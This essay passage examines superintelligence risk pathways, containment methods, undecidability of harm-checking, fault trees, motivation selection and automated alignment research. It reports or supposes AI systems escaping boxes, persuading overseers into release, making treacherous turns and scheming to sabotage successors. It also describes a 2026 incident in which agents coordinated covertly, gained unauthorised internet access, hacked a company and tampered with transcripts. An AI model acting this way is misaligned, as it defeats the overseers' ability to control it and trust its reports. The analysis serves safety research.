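Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that a superintelligence might need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage, and they list this among the objections that the book answers in *Resources for Chapter 6*. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the objection precise by dividing a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

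- T1: A superintelligent agent exists.
- T2: It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it acquires the knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns its knowledge into control over something dangerous, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

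"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years. Luuk's formula for a fast catastrophe is

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a.

The general premises therefore cover little of the pathway. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence bear mainly on T6, which Luuk sets aside as the alignment problem. How superintelligence arises falls entirely under T1, which Luuk assumes. The conditions in between concern things like laboratory experiments, passwords and who has to approve a decision.

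Luuk describes three typical pathways. In the first, dangerous machinery already exists, and only a narrow barrier of authorisation prevents its use. In the second, everything decisive happens on computers, where an AI can learn and act at great speed. In the third, the AI must first invent a new physical technology. Luuk thinks the third pathway can't be fast, because drugs, materials and machines need tests that take weeks or years however intelligent the tester is. Even Archimedes could not have found the theory of relativity without two thousand years of other people's observations and mathematics.

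Luuk then ran a simulation in which an agent tests one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is a number, β, giving the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)r.

If half the hypotheses are useful, a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) has a 0.95 chance of picking a useful one and an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) has a 0.55 chance, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. As useful hypotheses get rarer, this ratio approaches a limit of 9. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the gains it could. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical one takes 100. "Gates" are points where the agent has to wait for authorisation.

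| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

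A large speed-up does not guarantee a short time. The superintelligent agent has its biggest relative advantage in the physical scenario without gates, yet it still takes about 93 times as long there as in the digital scenario. Someone who predicts a fast catastrophe through new physical technology has to explain how the tests could be both well chosen and quick.

Luuk also concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital scenario, gates made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the ordinary agent. But the actual delay was shorter for the superintelligent agent, at 41 units compared with 56.

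The ceiling of 9 depends on β, which Luuk set so that an ordinary agent picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. Nobody has measured this figure for human scientists. Against an almost random agent, with β at 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000, and the superintelligent agent was 77 times as fast in the digital scenario without gates. The simulation also keeps the length of a test fixed, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent instruments that make later tests much quicker, or need fewer tests because it predicts their results. In an earlier paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala accepted that prediction has real limits but argued that AI could still improve substantially on human mental simulation and pattern recognition.

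Even if Luuk is right about physical technology, that doesn't establish safety. The six conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, and Luuk accepts that disaster could also come slowly or by accident. Sotala's chapter sets out a range of routes to disaster, which differ in how an AI might become capable, gain its independence and turn against people, and in how many AI systems might be involved. Luuk cites the chapter, along with an earlier fault tree by Barrett and Baum, as a precedent for the six conditions.

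### Combining links and pathways

Catastrophe looks less likely with each condition in Luuk's chain, because every link in a pathway has to hold, and more likely with each alternative in Sotala's list, because only one pathway has to succeed. The table combines these two effects using invented probabilities. Each pathway has six links, and each link has the same chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held.

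| Chance of each link | One pathway | Three independent pathways | Three pathways sharing two links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

If each of a pathway's six links has a 0.8 chance of holding, the pathway has a 0.8⁶, or 0.26, chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of three independent pathways succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or 0.60. If all three pathways share two of their links, both must hold for any pathway to succeed, and the chance falls to 0.8² × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³], or 0.51.

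The shared links matter more as the list of pathways gets longer. Ten independent pathways would give a chance of 0.95. Ten that share two links would give 0.64, which is the chance that both shared links hold, and adding more pathways could not raise it further. In Luuk's scheme, T1 and T6 are natural candidates for shared links, since every pathway needs a superintelligence that misuses its abilities. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking one step lowers the risk of that pathway, but that nobody can draw conclusions about total risk without looking for alternatives and for weaknesses that several pathways share.

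The number of links is partly a matter of taste, however. Someone who splits a link with a chance of 0.8 into two steps should give each about 0.89, so that the product stays at 0.8. Giving each step 0.8 would lower the product to 0.64 for no good reason. Optimists can make catastrophe look remote by adding steps in this way, while pessimists can make it look certain by counting pathways that differ only in detail as separate ones.

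### What needs a route

| Conclusion | What it rests on | Does it need a route? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could have goals harmful to people | Orthogonality, as a claim about possibility | No |
| An agent with open-ended goals would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off | Instrumental convergence | No, but a route has to produce such an agent |
| Good behaviour in a weak system doesn't prove that a stronger one is safe | The treacherous turn | No, with the same condition |
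| Harmful goals are likely | How the system acquires its goals | Yes |
| One system or project will dominate | Speed, and how quickly rivals catch up | Yes |
| People will get only one chance to correct mistakes | Speed, and how closely early systems resemble later ones | Largely |
| Catastrophe will follow within days | Available knowledge, speed of tests, access to dangerous systems | Partly, since the route affects what access AI already has |

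The conclusions that need no route make control a serious problem, but they do not justify the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That claim assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, so T1 can be left out of the calculation. To be 95 per cent confident of catastrophe through one pathway with five remaining links, someone would have to give each link a probability of about 99 per cent. Three independent pathways would lower the requirement to about 91 per cent per link. But if every pathway depends on the AI having harmful goals, that link needs a probability above 95 per cent however many pathways there are, and its probability depends on how developers build the system.

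Häggström defends both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, yet puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent. This figure can't be compared directly with the book's claim, because it allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Still, it shows that accepting both premises doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

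## What do arguments about containment assume about the thing contained?

If nobody can tell in advance what a superintelligence will want, it makes sense to look for a method of control that works whatever it wants. Containment looks like such a method, because a system with terrible goals does little harm if it can't act on them. The people who proposed the classic methods said little about how the system would arise, but their methods depend on assumptions about the system and its builders that are true for only some of the ways it could arise.

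### Isolation, tripwires and oracles

The simplest containment method is isolation. The builders run the system on computers with no network connection, give it no machinery to operate, and put the hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Nobody then has to predict what the system would do if it were free. But a system is useless if people get nothing out of it, so every practical version leaves some channel open.

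A tripwire lets the system work normally until monitors detect a sign of danger, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network, and then shuts it down. This helps only if the sign appears while shutdown still works, so someone has to know beforehand which early signs to look for.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a third method in *Thinking inside the box*, the oracle, which is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers, so a system with harmful goals could recommend something whose effects its users don't understand, or talk them into giving it more access. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions, which leaves much less room for persuasion.

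How useful a system can be through a narrow channel depends on the question. The channel works well when people already have a list of options and can check the choice. Suppose chemists have 1,000 compounds and want to know which is most likely to cure a disease. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and the chemists can test it in the ordinary way. If they want the design of a new machine instead, and the design fills a one-megabyte file, they need eight million yes-or-no answers, and a file that size can contain a great deal that nobody notices. Mathematics is an exception, because a small trusted program can check a proof of any length and report only whether it is valid.

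Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. This protects only against faults that the oracles don't share.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers described a more ambitious ideal, the "leakproof singularity". The builders create AI inside a simulated world, where it can act freely without affecting ours. They watch how it behaves in many situations before deciding whether to give it any access to our world, and they design the simulation so that nothing done inside it lets the AI escape. In principle, a series of AI systems could improve on one another inside the simulation.

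Chalmers conceded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. A superintelligence that knew about its observers could work out how to persuade them to release it. The builders would therefore have to keep information from leaking in as well. They could not talk to the systems or let them read human writing, and they would have to remove any quirk of design that hinted at a designer. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it despite these precautions. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages because, though imperfect, they are safer than giving new systems physical bodies.

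The argument about observation is stronger when the observer sees more. Someone who watches the simulated world for months could well fall for a performance. It is much harder to manipulate someone who sees only a daily count of how many simulated agents attacked each other, but that person also learns much less about whether the systems are safe.

The ban on incoming information is the bigger difficulty, because it excludes the way developers now build AI. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written, and a brain emulation would have one person's memories of the outside world. The strict version suits only a system that learns or evolves from scratch inside the simulation. That is close to rerunning evolution, which Bostrom expected to require enormous computing power.

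Simulating a world in enough physical detail for brains to work in it would take enormous computing power, so Chalmers suggested simulating a simple world and running the minds as separate programs. Systems that examined their own bodies would find no brain, so they could not easily upgrade themselves unless the builders gave them special access. The simulation also could not run faster than its underlying hardware allowed. If the systems turned out badly, the builders could slow the simulation while they worked on other systems. He preferred this to switching it off, which might amount to genocide if the systems were conscious.

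### Four things the builders need

The table sets out how far each method relies on four assumptions.

| Method | One identifiable system | A known moment when it becomes dangerous | Builders who want to contain it | Value through a narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes, since somebody has to know which machines to cut off | Yes, unless isolation starts on the first day | Yes, for as long as the system exists | Yes |
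| Tripwires | Yes, since the monitors need something to watch | Yes, and this matters most | Yes, since they could ignore the alarm or reset it | No |
| Oracle | Yes | No, if the limits apply from the start | Yes, since anyone could connect the answers to a machine that carries them out | Yes, and this matters most |
| Leakproof world | Yes | Partly, since observers must judge when release is safe | Yes, and they must give up human data | Yes, since observation is the only early benefit |

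A single secret project running one program on one group of computers might satisfy all four assumptions, and that is roughly the project Bostrom mostly had in mind. The AI route as it has developed fits them less well.

A commercial model runs as many copies, in several data centres and for customers whose purposes its developer may not know, so cutting off "the system" means cutting off a product. An open market of agents would have no single owner who could order a shutdown. It is also hard to tell when a system becomes dangerous, as METR found when it judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

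The weakest assumption may be that a confined system would keep its value. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code and runs experiments, which it could not do without access to the company's files and computers. An oracle could still advise researchers, but they would have to carry out its suggestions by hand, which would limit the feedback loop to human speed. A strict box around a research system would therefore slow the takeoff, so a company in a race has a strong reason not to build one. Developers who do try to confine a system can also fail, as in 2026, when several AI agents acted outside the test environments built for them.

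### Why a perfect harm-checker cannot exist

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set aside all these practical questions and argue from the mathematics of computing that total containment is impossible in principle.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can answer this correctly for every program and every input, although a checker can be right about many programs.

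Alfonseca and colleagues then ask for a harm-checker, a program called Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and its input D and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether running R on D will harm people. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to run a procedure that harms people.
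3. T is isolated, so it cannot hurt anyone while it runs. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

For example, suppose T goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm is then harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the program was safe to run.

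*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. A programmer writes an AI that contains a copy of the checker and runs that copy on the AI's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the AI misbehaves, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it behaves well, so the checker is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues move from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and could take at least one action that harms people. They assume nothing about how it was built. An emulated brain is a program, and so is a network of agents if the messages between them count as part of the computation. The theorem therefore does not depend on how superintelligence arises.

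### What the proof leaves open

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, largely because of how Alfonseca and colleagues define "containable". They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Never connecting the machine to anything would prevent the harm but would not meet this definition, because it would block harmless actions too. Step 3 of the proof even assumes that isolation in the ordinary sense is possible, since T must be able to run without affecting anyone. The theorem is about deciding which actions to allow, and it does not show that isolation fails.

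The undecidability result also doesn't stop a builder from refusing every program that nobody has proved safe. Such a rule would reject HaltHarm whenever the checker could not tell whether T halts. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, provided that the proofs were sound and the definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers might bring the error rate down to any level above zero, though the 2016 version of their paper doesn't include this concession. They don't add that a builder can choose which kind of error to accept. That choice matters because approving a harmful program might be catastrophic, whereas refusing a harmless one only means losing its benefits.

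*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a related objection, that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system.

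Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted that much. CSER replies that an AI can surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but we hardly call people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons.

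That seems right about the theorem. But coding agents are valuable because they write and run new programs, so forbidding this would make them much less useful to developers.

One of the paper's own examples also supports the critics. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size, on a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that even the five-state case was unsettled, because about 40 candidates had resisted analysis, and they expected checking a superintelligence for harm to be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case with a computer-checked proof, although there are nearly 17 trillion five-state programs. People could therefore determine whether each five-state program halts, even though the general problem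 is undecidable. The example does show how quickly the work grows with program size, since the best six-state program known in 2021 wrote more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a larger computer could follow a smaller one until it halted or repeated a state. This is little help in practice because, as Melo and colleagues observe, a machine with only one megabit of memory has 2 to the power of a million possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. The practical obstacle to verifying a large AI system is therefore much more serious than the theoretical one. An engineer can design a small program so that it is easy to prove things about it, but nobody designs the wiring of a scanned brain or chooses each of the billions of numbers in a trained neural network. So although the theorem applies however a superintelligence arises, the chance of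 verifying a particular one depends heavily on how it was made.

### Building systems that can be checked

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can verify every AI, and propose building systems from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that keep the whole system safe. They also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this, since each answer takes a set amount of arithmetic. In principle, somebody could test such a network on every possible input. But a 40-character question takes up 320 bits, which allows about 10⁹⁶ inputs, far too many to try.

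Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each answer, and if it rejects one, the user gets a harmless standard reply instead. If the judge always finishes running and always accepts the standard reply, the user receives only replies that the judge accepts.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining it the main difficulty. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write. But a judge that recognises every answer that would lead to harm would have to predict the answer's effects on the world, which is most of what the harm-checker was meant to do. A cautious judge that approves only a short list of answers is feasible, but it lets very little information reach the user.

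Running the model in a loop as an agent can undo the guarantee. The agent may never halt, and a judge that approves each step separately can miss a harmful plan made of individually harmless steps, as in the example of the agents tracing suppliers. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This ensures that the agent halts, but limits how long it can work.

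*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a system verified today may rewrite itself tomorrow. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Having a second AI check the first does not solve the problem, because a checker capable of auditing a general system is itself a general system that needs checking. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is no longer general.

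Arguments about containment therefore depend on how superintelligence arises. If people train each new model, they can freeze it, examine it and decide whether to release it. But any certificate for a program that rewrites itself every hour will soon be out of date, because the program will have changed.

But the conclusion goes further than the theorem. Although no algorithm can judge every rule of self-modification, builders can choose a rule that is easy to judge. Suppose a system may rewrite anything except a hardware-protected filter that removes one forbidden command from its output. The system can keep changing its behaviour for ever without the command ever appearing. Gumbau Mezquita classes containment methods of this kind as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, and would count this one as a loss of generality. Whether the loss matters depends on what the filter blocks.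 Losing one dangerous command might hardly matter, but a filter that prevented all harm would face the same problem as the judge.

### Limiting the takeoff or containing the result

People who want to contain a superintelligence can also intervene earlier, by preventing the system from becoming superintelligent. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) separates these two interventions with a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for systems such as nuclear power stations. The disaster is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, joined by AND where all must happen and by OR where one is enough.

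Barrett and Baum consider only superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement from a "seed" AI, which may be a new design or a brain emulation. In their tree a catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. Superintelligence can arise in this way.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the system's goals safe.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
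6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Containment here means anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including outside measures such as other AIs that restrain it. This definition is broader than those used elsewhere in the debate. It also sets a lower standard of success, because an AI that cannot dominate the world could still do enormous damage.

The third condition has two branches. In the first, limits on the takeoff fail. The takeoff may be hard, leaving no time to intervene, or soft, leaving time to do so, and either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. In the second branch, containment of the finished superintelligence fails, because the builders never used any or because the system escaped.

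Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if one branch "or" the other does, but their explanation requires both to fail, so that the AI becomes superintelligent *and* nothing contains it. The explanation must be the correct reading, since a superintelligence that stays in its box has not gained any advantage. If takeoff limits fail with probability 0.5, containment of the resulting AI fails with probability 0.75, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.38, while the chance that at least one fails is 0.88.

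They give no probabilities, so I invented the figures below to show how the route to superintelligence affects where the risk lies in the tree. Every row assumes a 0.5 chance that a superintelligence escapes from the box. The last column shows what happens if engineers cut that chance to 0.25.

| Route | Takeoff limits fail | Nobody uses a box | Containment fails overall | Overall, with a better box |
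|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program rewrites itself on hardware it already has | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| A laboratory improves its models over several years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Brain emulation, with hardware scarce | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Brain emulation, with hardware plentiful | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| An open market of agents | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

For the laboratory, the calculation is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.38. The sum in brackets is the chance that nobody uses a box plus the chance that somebody uses one and the system escapes.

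The self-rewriting program is hard to stop once it starts, but its builders know what they are building and can put it in a box beforehand. Most of the risk that anyone can remove therefore depends on how good the box is, and a better one cuts the total risk by a third. In the laboratory case, people have more chances to slow the takeoff, but they are less likely to use a box because the models are already doing much of the company's work by the time anyone there worries about superintelligence. In the open-market case, hardly anyone can use a box at all, so improving it makes almost no difference to the risk.

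The two rows for emulation show that the order in which technologies mature can matter as much as the choice of technology. If scanning works early, each gain in speed requires more or better computers, and people can restrict the supply. If scanning is the last obstacle, enough hardware for a rapid takeoff may already exist. Barrett and Baum similarly argue that an early start for seed AI in general could make the takeoff slower and easier to contain, but leaves less time to design a safe system. I assumed that people would often leave an emulation unboxed because they might regard it as a person with a right not to be locked up.

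Barrett and Baum allow that an intervention's value may depend on how superintelligence arises. They suggest that review boards that vet risky research might work better for brain-inspired AI that needs large dedicated projects than for AI that emerges from an existing network such as the internet.

The two branches can also fail together. If the program in the first row takes off before its builders expect, they may have no box ready, and the chance that nobody uses one rises from 0.2 to nearly 1. The overall chance of failure then rises from 0.54 to about 0.9, however well engineers know how to build boxes. To avoid this, the builders have to confine the program before it takes off, while it still seems too weak to need confining.

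## Which control methods depend on which route?

Like boxes, the other control methods work only on some routes, depending mainly on how fast the takeoff is, how many systems of comparable strength there are, what kind of mind results, and how much of the building is done by AI. According to *Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's notes on motivation selection, Bostrom thought developers should look for the set of methods that best suits their situation, since no single method is best everywhere.

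### Where a system's motives come from

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. Its designers may be skilled enough to give it the goal they chose. If they copied a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Instrumental convergence can be used even if nobody knows the final goal, but it only identifies a danger. Inheritance might provide some safety, but only if the builders start from a human mind.

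Augmentation, Bostrom's method of enhancing a mind that already has acceptable motives, relies on the enhanced mind inheriting those motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) points out that if enhancing human minds turns out to be the only way to reach superintelligence, augmentation is the only form of motivation selection available.

Its great attraction is that nobody has to write down what people value. But any flaws in the original person could grow with each upgrade. Danaher adds that even a kind person might, after becoming far more intelligent, conclude that it would be best if humanity ended. Commenters in the reading group worried that adding new brain structures might itself change a person's character drastically, as brain injuries can. Good character is also weaker evidence of how someone would behave than it seems, because nobody has ever held the power of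 a superintelligence. An emulation project, unlike biological enhancement, could at least save a copy before each upgrade and go back to it if the new version seemed wrong.

A neural network trained from scratch starts as random numbers, with no motives to preserve. One commenter suggested that an engineered AI tested for years might still be a safer starting point than a brain, because its builders could trace its safeguards. Developers similarly start from an existing system when they train a well-behaved model further. But they know the model's motives mainly from its behaviour, while they can judge a person partly from what they know about people in general.

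*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* gives a more hopeful view of AI that people teach. It proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through experience while its intelligence grows towards the human level. It also proposes that if such an AI then modifies itself repeatedly, it will end up with roughly the same values as people who keep enhancing their own intelligence. If both ideas are right, developers could use augmentation on a trained system, though the result would be no safer than enhanced humans.

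The other forms of motivation selection don't need a human mind, but they suit some systems better than others:

- **Direct specification** means writing out goals or rules. Danaher takes an example from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. A superintelligence might obey it by putting everyone into an artificial coma. The authors of a hand-written program could at least put a rule directly into the code. Developers of a trained network can only give it instructions or reward behaviour that fits the rule, and then try to find out what it learned.
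- **Domesticity** means giving a system modest goals. It suits services that each do one bounded job. It is harder to apply to a single powerful agent, since even an oracle might want ever more computers to make sure of its answers.
- **Indirect normativity** means giving the system a procedure for working out its values. It depends less on the kind of mind than on the speed of the takeoff. Danaher warns that a slightly wrong procedure could be devastating if the system has a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, people could examine the early results and correct the procedure.

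### Learning from mistakes

People usually make a technology safer by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Don't worry about superintelligence* (2016), Agar argues that we should expect this to work for AI. He accepts that nobody has solved the control problem, but thinks it is the sort of problem that ordinary progress solves. He compares it to building an electric car that can travel 600 kilometres on one charge. No battery could do that at the time, but engineers had good reason to expect their existing work to produce one. By contrast, nobody has reason to expect a time machine that can fetch a live tyrannosaur, so it would be silly to start building a cage for one.

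Agar's optimism rests on the idea that agency, the ability to make plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first AI systems with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a system for studying cancer decided to cause cancer instead, its operators would notice when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. They could then correct its programming and give it a kind of moral education as it became more capable.

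He also makes the fair point against Bostrom that showing people could not stop a hostile superintelligence does not show that they are likely to build one.

Agar's approach requires enough time to make corrections. Suppose it takes six months to notice a fault, find its cause, retrain the system and test the result. A ten-year takeoff allows twenty rounds of correction, a one-year takeoff allows two, and a one-week takeoff allows none. Repairing the damage can take even longer. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

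The approach also requires faults to show while the system is still weak, and in Bostrom's treacherous turn scenario they don't. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which AI really does become safer as it gets smarter. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, see it behave better as it gets smarter, and let it out. The trend reverses once the system is strong enough that it no longer needs people's cooperation.

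A treacherous turn can happen even if the system has never deceived anyone. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by being helpful and pleasant, so its behaviour improves with its abilities. Eventually it discovers that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the system had not yet formed it. Bostrom also describes a system that deliberately malfunctions in a way that leads engineers to trust a successor with the same goal.

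This is a serious reply to Agar, but it doesn't show that early faults will always stay hidden. The ability to conceal a plan presumably comes in degrees too, so the first systems to try would probably do it badly. The evidence so far partly supports Agar. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. But Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

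Fixing the visible faults can also make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a system has 100 faults and its testers can detect 90. After they fix those 90, the system passes every test but still has 10 faults. Users of a weak system may discover these without much harm, but if the system is strong enough to take over, the first sign of a remaining fault could be a disaster.

Agar's remedy also assumes a mind whose faults can be traced to particular lines of code. He writes that programmers could rewrite any offending lines, but a trained network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, so there is usually no such line. Developers can retrain the network, but they can't be sure that they have removed the cause as well as the symptom.

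### Checks between several systems

Agar expects many AI systems to restrain one another, much as human communities restrain violent members. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's notes on capability control, Robin Hanson hopes for something similar. He thinks people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, even if their values differ, and that AI systems could keep the peace in the same way. If so, developers wouldn't have to get every system's motives right.

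Relying on trade to keep a system cooperative requires several systems of comparable strength. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that an agent may cooperate as long as trade is the best way to get what it wants, but may stop once it can take those things by force. Bostrom's incentive methods, which reward a system for cooperating, have the same limit. Developers could protect the reward with cryptography so that the system cannot give it to itself. They could also make the system value distant rewards very little, so that a long-term plot is not worth the risk of detection. Both ideas assume that the developers stay in control of the reward.

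A fast takeoff could leave one system far ahead of the others before they can react. Even a slow takeoff might not produce a lasting balance. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* expresses doubt that starting with several powerful systems would do much to prevent one from dominating later, if domination is possible at all, and suggests that starting with several would make alignment much harder.

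The systems must also be willing to act against each other. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board they had set up. They gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident shows that a developer can't assume agents will stay separate just because their instructions say so. It doesn't show that AI monitors would collude, since these agents were not there to police each other.

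Even monitors that never communicate can fail at the same time. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways such techniques can fail. They argue that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of those actions. But the monitors might share blind spots, perhaps because they are copies of one model. If each still misses 10 per cent overall, but 5 per cent of dangerous actions are invisible to both and their other misses are independent, both will miss about 5.3 per cent. Adding more copies cannot bring that figure below 5 per cent. Systems from different developers might share fewer blind spots, and emulations of different people might share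 fewer still, though copies of one person would have the same problem as copies of one model.

### When AI does the alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave and choose as their developers intend. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, human researchers may not be able to keep up. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives this as the reason to automate alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a typical plan:

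1. Developers build AI agents that can do alignment experiments. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Working with people, the agents study the next generation of AI and help to estimate the probability that it is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the next generation, which helps to assess the one after it. People hand over more of the work each time.

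Under the plan, each generation vouches for the next, so a scheming agent could sabotage the research on its successor. Chan and colleagues describe this as misaligned systems "poisoning" the development of later ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming, because honest agents could produce convincing research with errors that nobody notices.

Much alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial situation, and judge how well the result predicts its behaviour when the stakes are real. They then have to combine many such results into one estimate.

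Combining results is difficult because they may share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 per cent and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the theory still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent. Treating the papers as independent would therefore understate the risk about a hundredfold, even if each paper was correct given the theory.

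Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse when AI does the work:

- Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
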